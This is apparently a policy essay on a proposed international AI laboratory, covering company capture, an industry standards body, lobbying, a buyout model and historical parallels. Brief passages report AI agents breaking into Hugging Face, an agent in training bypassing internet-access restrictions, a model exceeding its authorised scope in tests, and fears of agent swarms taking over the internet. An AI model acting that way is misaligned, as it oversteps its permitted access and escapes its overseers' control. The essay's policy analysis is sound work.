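| Co-investor | Partly open | Open if companies lend staff | Open if companies fund particular programmes | Open | Open unless their shares carry no votes |

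A company that combines roles opens more channels, as COMSAT did when it both managed Intelsat and voted as a shareholder.

Excluding companies still leaves them at least two channels of influence, information and staff. The laboratory CAIRNE wants would take no company money, but it would need to know what frontier models can do and which problems the companies have already solved, and the companies would decide how much of this to publish. CAIRNE also wants scientists to return to their companies after a stay at the laboratory.

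An exclusive mandate would gradually narrow both channels, because companies that stopped frontier work would lose their advantage in knowledge. But MAGIC would start with the companies' models and many of their former researchers. If its conflict-of-interest screening rejected everyone who had worked for a frontier company or owned shares in one, few people who can train frontier models would be eligible.

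The number of ways a company can influence a laboratory is a poor measure of the risk of capture. Other board members can see how a company votes and can outvote it, but they may never learn about a test result it withheld. For a laboratory that studies safety, a supplier that controls all the evidence could be worse than a co-investor with a few votes.

### What research on AI policy has found

The best-known study of capture in AI policy is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), for which Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. They asked what capture would look like, which companies had influence and how they used it. The experts most often named these channels:

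| Channel | Experts who named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or influencing which issues policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture, or influencing researchers, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management, or controlling what policymakers learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status, when officials defer to prestigious companies | 7 |
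| Media capture | 7 |

Agenda-setting at a laboratory would mean influencing its research programme. Academic capture matters too, because a laboratory that keeps company staff off its advisory committee may still appoint professors whose research those companies fund. Board seats are not among the most frequently named channels, probably because the study is about government policy and companies do not sit on ministries' boards.

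The interview figures count how many experts mentioned a channel, not how often companies use it or whether it works. Experts may have mentioned lobbying more than withheld information because lobbying is easier to see. The 17 interviewees follow American policy and may know little about how a company would behave inside a multinational laboratory.

Newer studies use public records instead. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines how public comments provide evidence to regulators, and *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses the US Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024. These records show what companies told officials, but they leave out private conversations.

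Capture can make rules too weak or too strict. The experts in Wei and colleagues' study worried mainly about missing or weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan for AI legislation "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than small ones, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article.

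*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for new rules to keep competitors out, though large ones have often turned existing rules to their advantage. It adds that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies may also try to influence a central AI regulator, because AI threatens their incomes. A public laboratory could face similar pressure, for example to leave medical diagnosis out of its programme.

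### The standards body that three companies are planning

In 2026 the frontier companies began designing a body to oversee themselves. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind. He has since given up running Google's AI work and now chairs Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

In July, Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States create a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers and is overseen by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under his plan, frontier companies would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities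 in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States.

Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need excellent staff and a lot of compute. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would consult the companies when writing its first tests, and later develop its own secret tests so that companies could not train their models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the frontier companies.

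This design initially leaves the information, specification and funding channels open. Hassabis's secret tests would later narrow the specification channel, and federal oversight was the main protection for the other two. He hoped to have the body running by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

The proposal quickly won support, including from people outside the frontier companies. Fortune (2026) listed Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the heads of the payments company Block and the software company Box as supporters. The Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, and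 the federal part of the plan stalled.

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the companies were going ahead anyway with plans to create the body without government oversight. It is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but the reports did not specify how it would enforce them. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and do not appear to have done so by early December.

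Certification is the most worrying of these tasks. If the new authority certifies auditors, the companies will pay their auditors and also run the body that decides who qualifies as one. All three companies signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a commitment to audits, risk reviews and outside evaluation. The signatories have since promised to hire external auditors by the end of December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These dates come from a White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

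### Is it a cartel?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but objected to who writes them and whose interests they protect. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* reports that he posted this on 13 September and that OpenAI confirmed the companies' joint work on a standards body two days later.

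None of the three companies seems to have answered Gomez directly. On the day of OpenAI's confirmation, Altman said it was good for the industry to coordinate and "make sure we have enough time to do this safely", according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. This explains why competitors might cooperate, but does not address Gomez's complaint that smaller companies have no part in writing the rules.

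The charge has some substance, because a cartel restricts competition by agreement and a coordinated slowdown would do the same, even if its purpose were safety. But Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, so Cohere might face no tests until it caught up. It would then have to submit its unreleased models to a body that its largest competitors had created and paid for. The large companies are also divided. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against the idea, according to Scripps News.

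### What carries over to a laboratory

FINRA shows that industry money does not by itself make a body dependent on its funders. American brokers who deal with the public have to join it and pay its fees, it can fine or expel them, and the SEC has to approve most of its rules. A broker therefore cannot punish FINRA by withholding money, the way a company could punish a voluntary standards body or a laboratory that relies on donations.

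An international laboratory could borrow this feature through a compulsory levy on frontier AI companies, which would raise private money without giving the companies the power to withdraw it. The levy would be politically difficult, since each member state would have to pass a law, and a country that hosts no frontier company could tax only those companies' sales within its territory.

The July proposal combined industry money with federal oversight, but by September only the industry part was moving ahead. Founders of a laboratory who accept company money first and promise to add public control later could also end up with only the money. They should write public control into the founding documents, as EFAI intends to do by making the states' consortium its shareholder.

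Gomez's objection applies to only some laboratories. A standards body can influence what a competitor may sell, whereas EFAI will do research alongside the companies. But under Intelsat for AGI, other companies would need the laboratory's approval for training runs above 10^27 operations. If the laboratory relied on its contractor's engineers to assess the requests, the contractor would in effect be judging its rivals.

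A laboratory with several member governments has some protection against capture, because a company would have to win over more than one of them. The protection is weak if one state holds most of the votes and also hosts the companies, as the United States would in Intelsat for AGI.

### Does commercial pressure override safety?

Capture would do less harm if companies reliably put safety first. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing dangerous models. It had previously pledged to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

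This is direct evidence that competition can weaken a safety commitment. Anthropic's condition has some justification, since a company that pauses alone may only let a less careful one take the lead. But the same reasoning would apply to any company without a large lead, so no company would pause in a close race.

OpenAI's conduct later that year suggests the opposite. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training bypassed restrictions on internet access. OpenAI then announced a wider pause in training for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*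 (2026).

OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The British law firm TLT (2026) also attributed the decision to alignment failures, meaning the model did not behave as its developers intended.

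The training pauses are weaker evidence than they look, because they followed embarrassing incidents and senators were already questioning the company. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence, since OpenAI gave up a planned product based on its own tests. But a model that exceeds its authority is also a bad product and could expose its developer to lawsuits, so the decision does not show what OpenAI would do with a model that customers wanted and only its safety staff worried about.

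Anthropic has also accepted delays since February. On 30 November, 11 days after the company's stock-market listing, Amodei wrote that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes his post. Ya Libnan also reports that Anthropic had recently pushed back its release schedule.

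Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the company sometimes makes short-term sacrifices to do the right thing, but says it doesn't always do so.

A call for caution can also benefit a company financially. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's point that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that when Amodei made it, Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares. A general slowdown would tend to preserve the leader's position. Amodei may still be sincere, but his company's financial interest makes it a poor choice to set the pace for everyone.

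Companies sometimes put safety ahead of commercial pressure, but that pressure appears to limit how long they will wait and under what conditions. They have accepted delays of weeks or months, often after an incident and while a major rival was also holding back. None has shown that it would stop for years while others continued. Amodei calls the race to the bottom "very real" and wants the law to bind every company. A laboratory that hires a company should therefore have the power to order a long pause, and should agree in advance to pay for it.

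### Public laboratories have distorting motives too

A public laboratory has no shareholders, but it must still defend its budget and produce results that governments can show their voters. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 is a warning that such pressures can compromise safety. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching in cold weather. Managers at NASA challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

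The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 flights, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. The fleet lost two shuttles in 135 flights, which is close to the engineers' estimate. Feynman suggested that managers may have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to keep government money coming.

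In this case the public customer pressed for the launch, and the private contractor gave in. The same could happen at a laboratory that hires an AI company, if governments are impatient for a result and the company is anxious to keep its contract.

The pursuit of national advantage can also keep a dangerous project going after its original reason has gone. The Manhattan Project began largely out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 it was becoming clear that Germany would not. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. An international laboratory would dilute any one country's ambitions, but a group of allies can also race against a rival, especially if they exclude China, as Belfield proposes.

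Prestige creates a subtler problem. Governments that have promised voters a world-leading laboratory will not want to hear that it is behind or that its best model is unsafe. A director who needs those governments to renew the budget may delay reporting bad news or announce a breakthrough too early.

These examples show that excluding companies removes only one source of pressure, though they do not show that public laboratories are as reckless as companies in a race. Founders could reduce the other pressures by guaranteeing the budget during a safety pause and giving the power to stop work to people whose careers do not depend on continuing it. At the average rate of spending in the European plan for a CERN for AI, finance ministers would have to accept paying about €1.2–1.3 billion for a six-week pause.

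### Safeguards and their costs

Non-voting shares give a company less leverage than a yearly contribution, because the laboratory keeps the money from selling them. But investors will pay less for shares without votes, or ask for something else in return, such as early access to models. Such shares can also shift power between governments, as they could under the draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI. The founders would therefore need a voting rule that share sales cannot change.

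Rebidding gives a contractor a reason to behave well, because it could lose the next contract. But each change of contractor would delay work while a new team learned the code, and a company that expected to lose would have little reason to document its work. The laboratory could pay separately for good documentation and withhold the money until an outside team had used it successfully. Rebidding also works only if the bidders are real competitors. Google was among the firms that planned to buy Anthropic shares before the listing, so it would gain a little even if Anthropic beat Google DeepMind to a contract.

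Conflict-of-interest rules can require staff to sell their shares in AI companies, stay out of decisions about former employers and wait before joining a company. Forced sales would deter some researchers, especially those facing a large tax bill. The United States lets federal officials defer capital gains tax when they have to sell assets to avoid a conflict, and the laboratory's members could do the same.

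Waiting periods cost more, because a researcher who waits a year loses touch with the field. If 100 researchers left each year and the laboratory paid each of them $1 million to wait, the total of $100 million would be more than 40% of EFAI's annual budget, but less than 1% of the annual budget in the European plan for a CERN for AI. Strict rules are therefore much easier for a large laboratory to afford.

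In-house expertise reduces the risk of capture through information and specifications, which is the hardest kind to prevent by other means. The laboratory's own staff would write the specifications, repeat the company's tests and design new ones that the company had not seen. They would need high salaries, their own compute and access to the models. Many would come from the companies, so strict conflict-of-interest rules would make them harder to recruit.

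The UK AI Security Institute, which has tested and studied frontier models for three years, shows that a government can build such a team. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out the practices the institute considers most urgent, but says it does not seek to mandate requirements for developers. A laboratory's experts would need more authority than that, including the right to reject a contractor's work. If the laboratory can afford only one safeguard at first, it should probably hire these experts, because without them it could not judge a bid or recognise a self-serving warning.

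## Whether companies would cooperate or lobby against it

An international laboratory with real power over frontier AI would need either the companies' consent or governments strong enough to overrule them. No government has yet proposed such a laboratory in a bill or treaty, so the companies' response must be inferred from what their leaders say about joint projects, how they have lobbied on milder rules, and how industries reacted when earlier public projects entered their field.

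### What the companies' leaders say

Demis Hassabis has spoken most warmly of a joint laboratory. In his ideal world, the best scientists would have worked together on the last stages of AGI in "a kind of CERN-like effort", according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis wanted to keep AI in the lab longer*. He accepted that this might take a decade or two longer. Instead, the release of ChatGPT in 2022 started a commercial race, and he now says he has to deal with the world as he finds it.

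At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too. "I think so," he replied, as quoted in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). This answer commits him to little while nobody expects the others to agree. That July he formally proposed a standards body, and he has compared its eventual international role with that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI's top table* (2026). Under an inspectorate of that kind, the companies would still train the models.

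Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called in September for slower progress. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of the next AI, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do whatever its rivals did.
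2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because of antitrust law.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

None of these steps creates a joint laboratory. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but he wants to gain that time without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead. A laboratory that absorbed Anthropic would end its commercial advantage, and one that shared control with other countries might end the American lead. In his November sequel, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which also rules out a moratorium like MAGIC's.

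Other leaders mostly welcomed the September essay. Musk and Altman agreed with it, and Hassabis said it pointed "towards the right path forward", according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*. Altman added that companies could start without an antitrust exemption or a new law. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reported that Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent auditors but insisted that a "handful of entities" must not control the AI ecosystem. His objection would apply even more strongly to a single laboratory.

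Amodei's essay links to an open letter from employees of frontier companies, also called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter doesn't commit their employers to anything, but it matters to a future laboratory because researchers would be the hardest asset for governments to transfer, and some of them evidently want a slower race. Supporting a slower race is still a much smaller commitment than leaving Anthropic for a public body.

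Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang took the opposite side. He called the warnings about AI "irresponsible" and thanked President Trump for "seeing through" them, The Standard reported. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), Trump had called the idea that AI would take over the world a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Huang and Amodei also disagree about China and open-source AI, according to *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips, which cost Nvidia sales.

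No frontier company appears to have offered to hand its frontier training to an international body. OpenAI's charter and its 2023 post come closest, but the charter's promise applies only if another project is already close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The companies' recent offers would let outsiders inspect and sometimes delay the work, but the companies would still do it themselves.

### What the companies have done

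Anthropic has slowed its own development without waiting for a law. It is delaying its next model by at least six weeks, and it now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, so investors apparently did not think a modest slowdown would ruin the company, but they might react differently to a plan to take over its main business.

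The companies' record on legislation is more mixed. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue them over serious harm. It also provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

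OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. OpenAI argued that frontier AI safety was a matter for federal law and that the bill could drive engineers out of the state. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of frontier AI companies, including some whose employers opposed it. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

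The companies objected mainly to the safety duties and liability, not to the public cluster. A narrower law, SB 53, followed in 2025 with Anthropic's support. It required large developers to publish their safety plans, and it also set up a consortium to plan CalCompute. Companies seem willing to accept a public computing project that takes nothing from them, so a laboratory like EFAI should meet little resistance.

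New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, led to a more expensive fight. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the law and asked for federal legislation when the governor signed it in December 2025. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a major donor to Leading the Future, a network of political committees that spent millions to keep the law's author, Alex Bores, out of Congress. Brockman gives his own money, so his donations don't represent OpenAI's official position, though they show what one of its most senior people wants.

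Leading the Future's nonprofit arm opposes state rules and wants Congress to override them, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. A federal draft from June would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, in exchange for federal duties on large developers. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two trade associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported it. Amodei, by contrast, wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and says that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits, according to passages that Mowshowitz quotes.

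AI interest groups' money for the 2026 US elections is fairly evenly divided. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports the sums raised, and UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* relays CNBC's count of spending on federal candidates, based on filings up to 20 October 2026.

| | Leading the Future network | Groups that want stronger safeguards |
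|---|---|---|
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million, for Public First Action alone |
| Spent on primaries | About $26 million | $32.1 million |
| Spent on the general election | About $8 million | $6.9 million |

CNBC puts the total spent at about $78.5 million, but the amounts in the table add up to $73 million. Anthropic gave half of the $80 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred its money from being used for elections, while Amodei personally gave $1 million to the Public First network. Meta planned to spend another $65 million on state contests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

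Spending did not reliably win races for either side. The two networks spent $21.3 million on the Bores race by Sledge's count, most of it apparently in his favour, and he lost. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that most of the candidates whom Leading the Future backed in competitive races lost in November, and that Brockman had withdrawn a planned donation of $25 million. These campaigns show that the frontier companies would not automatically act as a bloc, though none of the campaigns was about an international laboratory.

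### What it would take to buy a company's consent

A simple model can illustrate how a company might weigh an offer to join. Suppose a company is worth V if it stays independent. Governments plan to ban its frontier work and offer to buy it out first. If the company refuses, it spends L on lobbying, and the ban passes anyway with probability p, leaving it with nothing. Refusing is then worth, on average:

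(1 − p)V − L

The company should accept only an offer above this amount. The table gives this minimum price for three hypothetical companies that each spend $1 billion on lobbying. The second company has OpenAI's November valuation.

| Value if independent | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900 billion | $719 billion | $449 billion | $179 billion |
| $1,250 billion | $999 billion | $624 billion | $249 billion |
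| $20 billion | $15 billion | $9 billion | $3 billion |

Each ten-percentage-point increase in the chance of a ban lowers the $900 billion company's valuation by $90 billion. If $1 billion of lobbying reduced that chance by one percentage point, the valuation would rise by $9 billion. By this reasoning, a serious attempt at a ban would provoke far more spending than the combined $78.5 million that all the AI groups put into federal races.

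Among other things, the model leaves out that a company that lost the fight could still sell older or narrower AI models and might be awarded compensation by a court. If it kept $200 billion in these ways, its minimum price at p = 0.8 would rise from $179 billion to $339 billion. Using a stock-market valuation for V is also risky, because investors may already have allowed for the chance of a ban.

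If Anthropic sold and stopped competing, OpenAI would be worth more, so each company has a reason to wait for the others to sell first. Governments could respond by making every offer depend on all the leading companies accepting. Founders also care about more than money. One who thinks the AI race is dangerous might accept a low price, while another might refuse to give up control at any price.

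Chip makers would have different interests from the leading developers. A ban would reduce chip sales, but a laboratory that planned training runs three or ten times larger than today's could increase them. Governments could probably win chip makers' support by placing firm orders years ahead. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, objects even to talk of a slowdown, so the orders placed with Nvidia would have to be large, and the company would still worry about depending on one powerful customer.

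Cloud companies would mainly want someone to honour existing contracts. If a ban stopped Anthropic from paying its computing commitments of nearly $900 billion, these companies would be left with data centres and no tenant. They might accept an international laboratory that took over the contracts.

Trailing developers have less to lose, as the $20 billion company in the table illustrates, and they could gain access to models they could not afford to train. But they would give up the chance to overtake the leaders. Aidan Gomez's attack on the standards body suggests that Cohere would also resist any laboratory that its largest competitors seemed to run.

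### The seabed Enterprise

Governments have tried before to create an international public body in an industry that private companies wanted to enter. In the 1970s, American firms including Kennecott, US Steel and Lockheed explored the deep ocean floor for nodules rich in manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. Developing countries feared that a few rich states would take everything. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, therefore declared the seabed beyond national waters the "common heritage of mankind" and put an International Seabed Authority in charge of it.

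The Authority was to have its own mining company, the Enterprise. A private applicant had to propose an area large enough for two mines, and the Authority would reserve half for the Enterprise or for developing countries. Member states would finance the Enterprise's first mine with interest-free loans and loan guarantees. Miners had to make their technology available to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if it could not buy equivalent technology on the open market. This duty would end ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

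The mining companies objected that they would have to equip a subsidised competitor, and that the Convention did not guarantee them permission to mine. President Reagan refused to sign because he objected to the forced transfer of technology, limits on production, a voting system that he thought gave the United States too little influence, and a procedure that allowed the rules to be amended without American consent. Britain and West Germany did not sign either. A 1980 law already allowed the United States to license American seabed miners.

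By the early 1990s the Convention was about to enter into force with hardly any of the industrial countries that were supposed to pay for it. Metal prices had also fallen, so nobody was in a hurry to mine. In 1994, governments agreed to rewrite the seabed rules:

- Miners no longer had to transfer their technology. The Enterprise would have to buy it on the market or obtain it through joint ventures.
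- States no longer had to finance the Enterprise's first mine, and it had to start with joint ventures and follow the same rules as other miners.
- The production limits disappeared.
- Groups of states with major interests, including the largest consumers and investors, could block decisions in the Authority's council.

Most industrial countries then joined. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved it or the Convention. The Enterprise has never mined anything. In April 2025, a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, applied for permission to mine under the American law instead of through the Authority.

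The seabed companies got their way because their home governments could stay outside the treaty, which was of little use without those governments. American AI companies are in the same position. They would probably fight harder, because the seabed miners had only prospects to lose, while OpenAI and Anthropic have large revenues. Compulsory technology transfer was among the first things governments gave up in 1994, which is a bad sign for any laboratory that needs the companies' unpublished know-how. The laboratory does have one advantage over the seabed treaty, because the United States may come to want an agreement on AI for its own safety, whereas it could postpone seabed mining for decades without losing much.

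### The race for the human genome

The Human Genome Project did not need companies' consent, because it started before they did. It began in 1990, mostly with American public money, and planned to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA in 15 years for about $3 billion. From 1996, its laboratories had a policy of publishing new DNA sequences within 24 hours.

In May 1998, the biologist Craig Venter and Perkin-Elmer, a manufacturer of sequencing machines, announced a company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the human genome in three years for about a tenth of the cost of the public Human Genome Project. The public project divided the genome into large mapped segments and then sequenced each one. Celera shredded the whole genome and relied on computers to put the pieces in order. It planned to sell subscriptions to its database. It could also use everything the public project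 published, while the public project could not use Celera's data.

The public project responded by speeding up. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, increased its funding within days, and the project brought its deadline for a rough draft forward to 2000. Its laboratories bought many of the same new machines as Celera, from Celera's parent company, which profited from both sides. Talks about cooperation broke down in early 2000 over how long Celera could restrict the use of combined data. In March, President Clinton and British Prime Minister Tony Blair called for free access to raw genome data, and Celera's shares fell sharply.

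An official at the US Department of Energy then brokered a truce. The two sides announced their drafts together at the White House in June 2000 and published them separately in February 2001. Celera's customers had less reason to pay for information that was becoming free, so the company turned to developing drugs, and Venter left in 2002. The public project declared its work complete in April 2003.

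In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams estimated that Celera's restrictions reduced later scientific research and product development by 20 to 30%, even though they had all ended by 2003. Some genes were available only from Celera in 2001, and companies had to pay to use them until the public project sequenced the same genes. Williams compared these genes with ones that had always been public.

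This estimate could reflect Celera's genes simply being less interesting, so Williams also followed the same genes over time and found that research on them increased once the restrictions ended. The result does not apply to every kind of property right. In a later study, she and Bhaven Sampat found that gene patents had no important effect on follow-on research. Patents require the owner to publish the invention, whereas Celera restricted access to the data itself.

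The genome race shows that a public laboratory can compete with a hostile company, and that publishing its results can destroy the company's market. But the public project had an eight-year start and comparable machines, and there was only one genome to finish. A public AI laboratory would start behind, and its rivals would release a better model the following year. Racing did little harm in genetics beyond some gaps in the draft genomes, but in frontier AI, a public competitor that made companies hurry could increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

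### Does the campaign distract from binding rules?

Some advocates of AI safety think that campaigning for a laboratory wastes political effort. They argue that a new laboratory trying to catch up with the companies is politically realistic but would do little for safety. A pause combined with a merger of the companies would help, but they consider it unrealistic. In their view, the missing element is enforcement rather than research, so governments should first agree on "red lines", limits that no developer may cross, and then create an inspectorate to verify compliance.

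They are largely right about the catch-up laboratory. It leaves the companies free to race, so the companies have little reason to oppose it. A company could even praise a CERN for AI to look cooperative while resisting binding rules. This description does not fit Hassabis well, since he has also proposed tests that a model would have to pass before sale.

Binding rules are also closer to adoption than a powerful laboratory. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would let the US commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", WLRN reported. Amodei now wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. In a CNBC survey cited by UA.News, 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI until Congress had passed rules. A company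 can agree to rules much more readily than to a takeover, because it would rather lose some revenue during a 90-day wait than lose the business.

The claim that one campaign takes effort from the other has less support. EFAI's founders want European research and computing capacity, and most of their money comes from companies that would not otherwise have spent it on a treaty. ControlAI's Miotti has worked on both ideas, and moved towards a ban while keeping a laboratory in his longer plan. But politicians' time is limited, and a minister who has just opened a laboratory may feel that he has dealt with AI safety, so founders should not promote a research centre as protection against dangerous models.

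An exclusive laboratory needs binding rules first, because its monopoly is itself a binding rule. In the bargaining model, a credible threat of such a rule also lowers the price of the companies' consent by hundreds of billions of dollars. A small laboratory that studies safety could open before the rules exist. A regulator with the power to block a model needs people who can test it, and the laboratory could train them while governments are still negotiating the law.
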